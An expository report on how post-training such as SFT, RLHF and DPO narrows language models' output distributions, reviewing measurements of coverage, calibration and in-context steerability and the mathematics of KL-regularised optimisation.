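# Post-training methods that aim to keep a language model usable as a predictor

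## What a predictor does and what standard post-training changes

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, developers train the network on a very large body of text, most of it from the web, to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. This produces a base model. Post-training, which covers all the later training that shapes behaviour, turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, the assistant that most people use. It makes the model much easier to use, but it also tends to narrow the range of the model's outputs and weaken the effect of context that ought to change them. Several groups of researchers, for rather different reasons, have proposed methods that aim to provide the same control over behaviour without narrowing the outputs.

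*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, illustrates the difference with two models' outputs for the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. The base model's text is a poor answer, but it is a reasonable guess at how a web page containing those words might continue.

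### A distribution over continuations

Formally, a language model defines a probability distribution over whole texts. The chain rule of probability splits that distribution into a product of forecasts, one for each token given its history:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Predicting text one token at a time reduces the outcomes at each step from all possible texts to the tokens in the vocabulary, as *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains. Conversely, any distribution over texts induces a distribution of completions for every prefix it can produce, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A prompt to a base model is therefore a prefix, and the output is a sample from the model's distribution of completions for that prefix.

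The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after some context the corpus continues with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 has an expected loss of about 0.67, which is the lowest possible. A model that gives it 0.99 has an expected loss of about 1.85, because its loss is large whenever "no" comes next. This makes the loss a strictly proper scoring rule, which *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines as one whose expected score is best only when the forecast equals the true distribution. The loss therefore penalizes both underestimating and overestimating a token's probability, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to a token that does occur approaches zero.

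That argument concerns a perfect minimum, which no real model reaches. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect calibration (agreement between probabilities and observed frequencies) from imperfect models as well. If a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer across some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by moving some probability away from the top answer whenever its confidence is 70%. Pretraining should find such simple corrections, so a well-trained base model should have few left to make. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such correction would lower its loss. They partly assume that real training removes these corrections, though their experiments support this. They sampled answers from models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters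 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. Base models that replied in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, and so did having the model write out its reasoning first.

None of this makes a base model truthful. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, since birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Calibration alone is also a weak requirement, because a uniform distribution over all strings is calibrated by their measure, even though it contains no information about the language.

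### Three properties and one survey question

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) describes three properties that a good conditional predictor needs, which this report calls the predictor properties. Such a predictor covers the plausible outputs, gives them calibrated probabilities, and shifts those probabilities correctly when the context changes. The paper's measurements on three model families indicate that current post-training can damage all three properties.

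Suppose that 30% of people in a country answer "very" to the survey question "How important is religion in your life?", 25% answer "rather", 25% "not very" and 20% "not at all" (the figures are invented). A model with good coverage, asked for one respondent's answer with no further context, will produce all four answers over repeated samples. A model that returns "rather" every time has lost coverage, even though each of its answers is valid. Researchers call this concentration on one or a few answers mode collapse. For open-ended requests such as story ideas, where nobody can list the valid answers in advance, a common measure of coverage is yield, the number of distinct valid outputs in a fixed number of samples.

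It is easier for a model to produce all four answers than to give each the right probability. A model that gives "rather" 85% and each of the others 5% will eventually produce all four, but its probabilities are wrong. When the target distribution is known, as with a published survey, distributional alignment is how close the model's probabilities are to it.

Suppose the prompt also says that the respondent attends a religious service every week, and that this is true of 60% of the people who answer "very", 20% of those who answer "rather", 4% of those who answer "not very" and 1% of those who answer "not at all". Bayes' rule multiplies each starting share by the matching figure and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives about 74%, 21%, 4% and 1%. A model can err by staying too close to the national figures, or by predicting "very" with near certainty even though about a quarter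 of weekly attenders would answer something else. The second error is stereotyping, and a crude test of whether the model responds to context would count it as a success.

Conditionability is how far context can move a model's output distribution. Sorensen and colleagues measure it as in-context steerability, the use of descriptions or examples in the prompt to override a model's prior and fit a new source of data. They distinguish this from the more familiar use of examples to elicit an ability the model already has, as when three translated sentences indicate that the task is translation. In a survey task, the context carries new information, and the model should revise its distribution accordingly.

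### What post-training does to the distribution

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training on prompts paired with good responses. They use the same next-token loss as in pretraining, but mask the prompt so that the model learns to predict only the response. A chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens, marks whose turn it is. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used about 10,000 examples at this stage by Lambert's account, and Tülu 3 used about a million. Since the loss has not changed, SFT still fits a distribution, but it is now the distribution of an assistant's responses, and a typical dataset has only one response to each prompt. Given the survey question, the model predicts what a helpful assistant would write rather than what a member of the public would tick.

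Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt $x$, and developers train a reward model $r$, usually a language model with a single number as output, to predict the choice. The standard form is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

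$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model (most often the SFT model), and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes departing from it. The reward term is largest when all the probability is on the single highest-scoring response. In this objective, only the KL term keeps probability spread across more than one response. The optimal balance between the two terms has an exact solution.

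Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating text during training. Its derivation turns the exact solution around, so that the reward becomes $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity cancels when one compares two responses, which leaves a loss on the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$:

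$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss constrains little beyond the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one by more, and that the freed probability may go to outputs absent from the preference data. This may not matter to someone who cares only about the best response, but it is a defect in a model used as a predictor.

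Developers have since added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer to, for example, a mathematics problem. When a problem has one checkable answer, there is even less reason for training to preserve alternatives. For several large models of 2026, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, developers finished by distilling multiple specialist models into one.

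### Forward and reverse KL

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and its value depends on the order in which one takes them. Let $p$ be the reference or target distribution and $\pi$ the model in training. Forward KL takes the expectation under $p$, and reverse KL takes it under $\pi$:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

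The survey shows how forward and reverse KL differ. Let $p$ be the national figures, and let $\pi$ collapse entirely onto "very". The forward KL is infinite, because $\pi$ gives no probability to answers that 70% of people choose, while the reverse KL is only about 1.2. Now let $\pi$ keep the national proportions but put half its probability on gibberish that has a one-in-a-million probability under $p$. The forward KL is about 0.7 and the reverse KL about 6.2. Forward KL penalises missing what the target covers, and is usually called "mode-covering". Reverse KL penalises outputs that are unlikely under the target, and is usually called "mode-seeking". RLHF uses reverse KL, which guards well against gibberish but rather poorly against collapse.

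Sources differ in how they name and write the two KL directions. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the same two formulas but calls the forward direction "zero-forcing", a label most writers use for the reverse. Lambert's book uses the letter P for the model in training in one place and for the target in another. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) combines both directions in a single fine-tuning objective, with a forward KL to the data and a reverse KL to the reference model. The direction is clear once one knows which distribution supplies the samples and what the other distribution is.

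The target of a KL divergence matters as much as its direction. According to Lambert, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning matched or beat SFT on new tasks and forgot less of the old ones. One might expect SFT to preserve more of a model's breadth, because minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising forward KL to the training data, and forward KL covers its target. But the target in SFT is the new dataset, and the loss has no term for whatever the base model covered before, which partly explains the result.

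Coverage is not always useful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on mathematical reasoning. Reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more spread out than was useful for the task. This result comes from one small model and one kind of task, but developers now devote much of their post-training to that kind of task.

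### Who wants the properties, and what they might cost

One motive comes from AI safety. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose using language models as predictors of the world and steering them by careful conditioning. They compare the training data to the view from a camera, which a model can predict well only if it represents much of what lies behind that view. A prompt then works as an observation. For example, if the prompt describes a researcher starting a project and asks for the record of its outcome a year later, the model must predict the work in between. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of such models, mainly because prediction is a simple objective and training is therefore more likely to instil it as intended. They also warn that a good predictor may infer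 that an AI system, possibly a malign one, wrote the text and predict that system's output, which could be fatal. They suggest choosing conditions that point to human authors, which helps only if the model's distribution changes with its context. They are unsure whether a model still counts as a predictor after RLHF.

The other motive is that predictors have ordinary uses. Someone who wants an email in their own style needs a model that can adapt to a few samples of their writing. A social scientist may want simulated answers that vary as they would in a real population, and a novelist or a chemist may want fifty different ideas to choose from. Sorensen and colleagues add that an agent with calibrated estimates of a user's wishes could act when it is confident and ask when it is not. These uses are easier to test than the safety proposal. Researchers can compare a simulated population with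 a real survey, but Hubinger and colleagues' plan requires sound predictions under conditions that nobody has observed, so good survey results are only partial evidence for it.

These gains have to be weighed against helpfulness, which covers three things that evaluations measure separately. Instruction-following is whether a response does what the prompt asked, including constraints such as "in five words". Chat quality is how often people, or a model acting as judge, prefer the response to a competing one, as on the comparison site Arena. Task accuracy is how often the model is right on problems with a definite answer, such as the school mathematics in the GSM8K benchmark. A method can keep one of these and lose another. Small differences in scores may be noise. Lambert cites the Olmo 3 project, which found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most post-training evaluations even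 with the set-up held constant.

A developer who wants to keep the predictor properties can intervene at five points:

- the pretraining data, by marking text with tokens that record some property of it, so that a user can later ask for that property;
- the reward, by paying for variety or by specifying a whole distribution to aim at;
- the regulariser, by changing the model that the penalty anchors to, its strength or its direction;
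- the supervised data, by training on many samples from each distribution in place of one ideal response;
- the weights, by averaging the parameters of the base model with those of the fine-tuned one.

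## How conditionability is measured, and what instruction-tuned models lose

Whether any of these interventions works depends on how one measures the predictor properties. Researchers mostly use four measures: a model's loss on new examples from a source described in the prompt, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, its divergence from a known distribution, and its yield. A model can do well on one and badly on another, which is easiest to see by computing all four for the same forecast.

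### Four measures of one forecast

Suppose 50% of a population gives answer A to a survey question, 30% gives B and 20% gives C. A perfect forecast is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A model that has largely collapsed onto A gives (0.95, 0.04, 0.01).

The k-shot negative log-likelihood tests whether a model learns from its context. The tester writes a description $z$ of the task, adds $k$ examples that all come from one person or one source, and records the loss on the next one:

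$$\mathrm{NLL}(y_{k+1})=-\log p(y_{k+1}\mid z,y_1,\dots,y_k)$$

If the model picks up the person's habits, the loss should fall as $k$ grows. For a randomly chosen member of the population above, the expected loss is 1.03 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for the perfect forecast and 1.91 for the collapsed model. Testers often also report accuracy, which measures only how often the most probable answer was correct. Both forecasts favour A and are right half the time, so they have the same accuracy.

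Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence, usually into ten bins, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. If we count only the top answer to each question, the collapsed model is 95% confident but right 50% of the time, so its ECE is 0.45. ECE needs only individual outcomes, so it works even where nobody knows the true distribution. But a forecaster who gave (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for every respondent, regardless of context, would have an ECE of zero and no steerability.

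When the target is known, most researchers use the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. It compares the target $p$ and the model $q$ with their midpoint $m=(p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

In the example, the midpoint is (0.725, 0.17, 0.105). The target's KL divergence from the midpoint is 0.113 and the model's is 0.175, so the average is 0.144 nats. The measure ranges from 0 to about 0.693, is symmetric between the two distributions, and stays finite when a model assigns an answer zero probability. Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because some may report the square root, called the JS distance, which is 0.38 here.

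Yield hardly registers the problem. In 100 samples the collapsed model would produce, on average, 2.6 of the three answers.

| Measure | Perfect forecast | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of top answer | 50% | 50% |
| Expected loss (nats) | 1.03 | 1.91 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.45 |
| JS divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.144 |
| Distinct answers in 100 samples | 3 | 2.6 |

### Base and instruction-tuned models compared

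Sorensen and colleagues applied all four measures to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built Spectrum Suite, which has more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, including one respondent's survey answers, one viewer's film ratings, haikus, and draws from random distributions. For the k-shot tests, they fitted a description and a series of examples into 1,024 tokens and averaged the results across numbers of examples. An instruction-tuned model might do badly just because the prompt does not look like a chat, so they tried three prompt templates on each one and kept the best result.

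On tasks with a fixed set of answers, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, raised it in 7, and made no significant difference in 33 (the published counts omit one comparison). Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train these models on. On free-text tasks, the instruction-tuned models had a higher loss in 117 of 144 comparisons, tied in 25, and had a lower loss in 2.

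Instruction tuning worsened loss much more than accuracy. When Gemma predicted individual answers to the World Values Survey, instruction tuning lowered its accuracy from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10 and its calibration error from 0.015 to 0.223. Most of the damage in this case is overconfidence. Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell significantly in nearly half of the comparisons, and sharpening a distribution does not change which answer is most likely. In those comparisons, the instruction-tuned model also ranked the answers less well.

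The effect of instruction tuning differed considerably across the three model families. On fixed-answer tasks, Gemma and Qwen had a higher loss after instruction tuning in all 50 of their comparisons, while Llama's was higher in 11, unchanged in 11 and lower in 3. On five held-out tasks, calibration worsened in every comparison for Gemma and Qwen but improved on four of the five tasks for Llama. Turning a base model into an assistant therefore does not automatically make it worse on these measures. Sorensen and colleagues compared only finished models, so their results don't show which stage of training is responsible.

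The results for distributional alignment are more uniform. Across seven datasets, the JS divergence from the target was higher after instruction tuning in 20 of 21 comparisons, the exception being Llama on a task about draws from an urn. On a set of opinion questions from many countries, for example, it rose from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama. The measure favors the base models in one respect, because it ignores any probability placed on invalid answers. With no examples in the prompt, base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, compared with more than 90% for the instruction-tuned models.

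The same weakness also affects how many distinct valid outputs a model produces. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 generation tasks with many valid answers that a program could check, and drew 100 samples for each. Given only a task description, base models averaged 5.8 distinct valid outputs, because fewer than a fifth of their outputs were valid, and instruction-tuned models averaged 11.7. With three examples added, the base models overtook them, rising to 44.2 while the instruction-tuned models rose only to 20.7.

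### Eliciting a skill and steering a distribution

Instruction tuning has not made models worse at using examples in general. On eight datasets that test ordinary capabilities, with the same k-shot set-up, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons, left it unchanged in 13 and lowered it in 2. One comparison is again missing from the published counts.

This fits the earlier distinction between eliciting an ability and steering. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the right answer would change if the examples came from somebody else. The right prediction of someone's next film rating would change, while the answer to an arithmetic problem would stay the same.

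Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create priors too strong for examples to override, or that developers may optimise too hard for tasks with one right answer or for particular benchmarks. They tested none of these explanations. By Bayes' rule, a strong prior could keep a few examples from changing which view a model finds more probable. Suppose each example is three times as likely if the respondent holds an unusual view as if they hold the common one. A model that starts with even odds gives the unusual view a 75% probability after one example. A model that starts at 1% needs five examples to put the unusual view above 50%, and many of the tests had room for only two or three.

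### One-sided training under controlled conditions

Researchers cannot tell from released models what causes the loss, because developers train them on many kinds of data and reward at once. For *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) therefore trained models toward a single known target and measured them during training. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of a cultural dimension. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, and the answer reflects how far a person avoids uncertainty. Other dimensions include individualism versus collectivism and acceptance of hierarchy. For each of the six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model toward each end, for twelve runs in total. They held out about half the questions for testing, including every question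 about work and family.

The tests separate three things:

- The default is the answer to a neutral question.
- Steering adds an instruction to answer according to a stated principle, such as personal autonomy. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows the instruction in both directions.
- Recognition asks which of the two answers fits the principle, and makes clear that the model's own preference is beside the point.

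If steering fails while recognition succeeds, the model can identify the requested answer but does not give it. If both fail, the model may be unable to identify the answer.

The experiment applied supervised fine-tuning to Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that was already an assistant, so it measures the effect of further one-sided training, not of turning a base model into an assistant. The free-form scores come from a language model that rated written answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the trained side or the requested view. Llama's averages over the twelve runs are below.

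| Llama 3.1, unseen questions | Start | After one-sided SFT | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable both ways | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised both ways | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form, told to take the untrained side | 6.28 | 5.12 | 6.63 |

More training steps made the models less steerable. After 48 updates on one question each, steerability had dropped from 88% to 27%. The drop was as large on questions about work and family as on new questions about the topics used in training, so the models had learned a general leaning as well as specific answers.

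The loss is much smaller in written answers. Late in training, models picked the trained option almost every time, even when told to choose the other. Yet when they had to answer in their own words, they still argued for the other side, though less firmly than before, so it is doubtful that training had erased the opposing view. A model that chooses the trained option whatever the question scores zero on recognition, so the 11% recognition score may reflect a habit of choosing that option as much as an inability to tell the two apart.

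Weaker regularisation also increased the loss, though the evidence is less consistent. Dierking and colleagues write the weight of the KL penalty as $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ in their paper means a weak penalty; the figures here are the weights themselves. In DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, steerability and recognition stayed above 80% with a weight of 2 and fell below 25% with a weight of 0.05. The default collapsed almost completely at every weight, so a strong penalty can preserve steerability without preserving a balanced default. In RLHF on Llama, steerability on multiple-choice questions fell faster under a weaker penalty. On free-form answers, the weaker penalty preserved more steerability, with a final steering score of 5.38 at a weight of 0.001 and 4.31 at 0.1, and the loss depended on the length of training. The default also shifted when the preferences were not unanimous. When they reversed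 a quarter of the preference labels, the default under the weakest penalty still moved to the trained side on 93% of questions, and with 45% reversed it did so on 70%.

The last column of the table shows the most encouraging result. Dierking and colleagues took the collapsed Llama models and trained them only on recognition questions, with no steering instructions. Steerability rose from near zero to 95%, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. The default weakened noticeably in two of the twelve runs, in one case to 35%. If this holds more widely, a developer could keep a chosen default and still restore the model's response to context. However, recognition and steering prompts have similar wording and nearly identical formats, so some of the gain may be transfer between them. Dierking and colleagues also do not claim that lost recognition causes lost steerability.

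A second experiment gives a reason for that caution. It again trained toward one group, this time using Pew survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition tuning then raised steerability to 66%, well below the level reached on the cultural questions. The paper also introduces an objective called stance-distribution matching, which controls the default itself.

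### When instruction-tuned models score higher

Another benchmark appears to reach the opposite conclusion about instruction tuning. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, from moral dilemmas to economic choices, and asked 45 models to predict how a group of people had responded. Their score uses the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and compares the model $Q$ with a uniform guess $U$ as predictions of the human distribution $P$:

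$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. The collapsed forecast from the earlier example would score −170, because its distance from the target is 0.45, compared with 0.167 for the uniform guess. For stability, the benchmark itself divides by the uniform guess's average distance over a dataset. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Instruction tuning generally improved the scores of larger models, raising Qwen2.5-72B from 13.3 to 27.6. It often made small models score worse, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct scored −21.4.

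The conflict with Spectrum Suite comes mostly from different ways of obtaining the distribution. Hu and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters for base models, but asked instruction-tuned models to write out percentages, as in "Option A: 30%", because this worked much better than reading their token probabilities. A request for percentages has a right answer, so it is closer to eliciting knowledge than to sampling from a distribution. An instruction-tuned model can report that 30% of people choose A and still choose A every time when asked to answer as one of them.

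Someone who needs percentages for a short list of options may do better asking an instruction-tuned model to state them. But stated percentages are of little use for stories, emails or the long conditional documents that Hubinger and colleagues have in mind, because nobody can list the options and the samples themselves have to vary.

Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning helped on questions where most people agree and hurt on questions where they are divided. They attribute this to the opposing effects of better instruction-following and a narrower distribution. The average score on a benchmark made up mostly of consensus questions could therefore hide the harm on divisive ones.

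NoveltyBench, by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, measures variety in open-ended replies. It identifies duplicates with a trained classifier, because exact string matching would count two rewordings of the same joke as different. Sorensen and colleagues ran the Gemma models on 100 of its prompts and had people judge whether the replies were valid. With four sample chats in its prompt, the base model gave valid replies only a little over 40% of the time, but it still produced more distinct valid replies than the instruction-tuned model. The measured difference in variety in this comparison was therefore not just a difference in wording.

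### How the measurements can mislead

Prompt format can change a result even when what the model could predict stays the same. Dierking and colleagues trained models to answer in full sentences but measured the probabilities of the letters A and B. Llama initially put over 90% of its probability on the two letters, but only 13% after RLHF with a penalty weight of 0.1, so the comparison between A and B then covered a small part of what the model would have written. They checked the supervised runs for this problem and found that steerability was just as low in the six that still put at least 80% on the letters. Their RLHF figures have less support. Every configuration was run only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary with the random seed.

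The sampling temperature, a number that divides the model's log-probabilities, also affects how varied its outputs are. At a temperature of 5, the collapsed forecast (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) becomes about (0.52, 0.27, 0.21), very close to the target. A collapsed distribution may therefore still contain most of the right information. Raising the temperature rarely solves the problem in practice, because the best temperature differs between questions and a high one turns longer texts into nonsense.

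Variety is also easy to mistake for calibration, and a method that raises only yield may leave a model no better as a predictor. In the earlier example of weekly churchgoers, a model that chose among the four answers at random would have the highest possible yield, but its JS divergence from the true shares would be about 0.18, slightly worse than the collapsed forecast's 0.144.

Persona-following raises a similar difficulty. In the Stanford lecture *Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen (2025) distinguished steerable pluralism, in which a model takes on a requested perspective, from distributional pluralism, in which its answers match those of a population. He noted that post-training can help with the first, because following instructions is a form of steering. Miehling and colleagues' *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* tests steering by persona descriptions. A test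 of this kind could reward the stereotyping described earlier, such as answering "very" every time the model plays a churchgoer. Dierking and colleagues' steering test has the same limit. They tell the model to follow a principle without exception and count a success whenever the requested answer is the more probable one, whether its probability is 51% or 99%. A large drop on this test is strong evidence of lost conditionability, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model would shift its probabilities by the right amount. K-shot loss measures that more directly.

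The most capable systems are the hardest to test. Computing a model's loss on a given text requires its probability for every token, and developers of closed models often do not provide these probabilities. Researchers can draw samples instead, but with 100 samples, an estimate of a 30% share has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and the samples are almost no help in estimating the probability of a particular paragraph. The base versions of these systems are usually private too, so outsiders cannot measure what post-training changed. Spectrum Suite's comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models cover models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether larger models would show the same declines.

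## What a KL penalty makes the model converge to

RLHF maximises reward minus a reverse-KL penalty, and the exact solution to that problem helps to explain mode collapse. If the solution is itself a collapsed distribution, optimising the objective better will bring the model closer to collapse. If trained models collapse even though the solution is spread out, the cause is how they were trained.

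### The optimum under a reverse-KL penalty

Take a single prompt, and let $p(y)$ be the reference model's probability for response $y$, $r(y)$ the reward and $\pi(y)$ the probability under the model in training. The reward term and the penalty are both averages over the model's own outputs, so they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

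The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$. Nothing in $Z$ depends on the model in training, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are equal. The unique optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, often called the Gibbs distribution: the reference distribution multiplied by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, then normalised. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for any $\beta$.

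Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three answers, A, B and C, whose rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the optimal probabilities are about 60%, 33% and 6%, close to the reference model's. With $\beta=0.1$, they are 42%, 58% and 0.05%. With $\beta=0.01$, A falls to about 0.01% and B gets nearly all the probability, although B's reward is only 0.1 higher than A's and the reference model gave A twice the probability.

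### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and the optimum is the posterior. To derive this, they take a reward that is never positive, set $\beta=1$, and treat $e^{r(y)}$ as the probability that text $y$ passes some test. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimum is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. The RLHF objective is then a lower bound on the log-probability that a text from the reference model passes. Maximising such a bound is a standard way to approximate a posterior, called variational inference.

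The earlier survey on religion is an example of this. Suppose the reward for each answer is the logarithm of the share of people giving that answer who attend a service every week. With $\beta=1$, the optimum is the forecast that Bayes' rule gave for a weekly attender, which puts about 74% on "very". So reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can, in principle, produce a calibrated conditional prediction.

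It does so only if the reward is a log-likelihood and $\beta$ has the matching value. Setting $\beta=0.1$ raises the likelihood to the tenth power. The result still has the form of a Bayesian posterior, but it treats the evidence as ten independent observations that the respondent attends weekly, and the answer "very" gets more than 99.99% of the probability. A reward model's scores are not log-likelihoods of anything a forecaster would condition on, so no value of $\beta$ is correct in this sense. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing $\beta$.

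They use the Bayesian reading to explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the model would collapse onto the highest-scoring response, even if exploration were perfect and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also point out that some methods that minimise a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning, so they credit RLHF's success more to the penalty than to maximising reward. Hubinger and colleagues rely on this result when they ask whether RLHF only conditions the base model.

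Since the prior is usually the SFT model, the penalty keeps the trained model close to a distribution of assistant responses that may already be narrow. A developer could also penalise divergence from the base model. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that with several reverse-KL penalties, the reference distribution in the formula becomes a weighted geometric mean of the reference models, normalised to sum to one. A geometric mean is close to zero wherever any model's probability is close to zero, so adding the base model would only partly restore answers that the fine-tuned model had almost eliminated.

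### How the penalty strength decides between answers

The formula is easier to interpret for two answers at a time, because $Z$ cancels. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build most of their analysis on the resulting log-odds:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

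GX-Chen and colleagues describe $\beta=0.001$ as a commonly used value. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Each increase of $\beta$ in the reward difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The odds would stay within ten to one only if the rewards differed by no more than about 0.0023, and few reward models are likely to be that precise. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

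When one answer has the higher reward and another the higher reference probability, exactly one value of $\beta$ makes them equally probable at the optimum. In the three-answer example that value is about 0.144, and A is more probable than B only when $\beta$ is larger. GX-Chen and colleagues describe $\beta$ as a knob for choosing between likely answers with lower rewards and unlikely answers with higher ones. Near the value that makes the two answers equally probable, the optimum gives both substantial probability, but that value differs between prompts, and a training run normally uses one $\beta$ for all of them.

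By the same arithmetic, a small majority among raters can become near-unanimity in the model. If 55% of raters prefer one response and 45% the other, a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits them exactly will score the first response 0.2 higher. With $\beta=1$, the optimum multiplies the reference odds of that response by 55/45, but with $\beta=0.05$ it multiplies them by about 55. This may help explain why Dierking and colleagues' models still moved to the trained side on most questions when 45% of the preference labels favored the other side.

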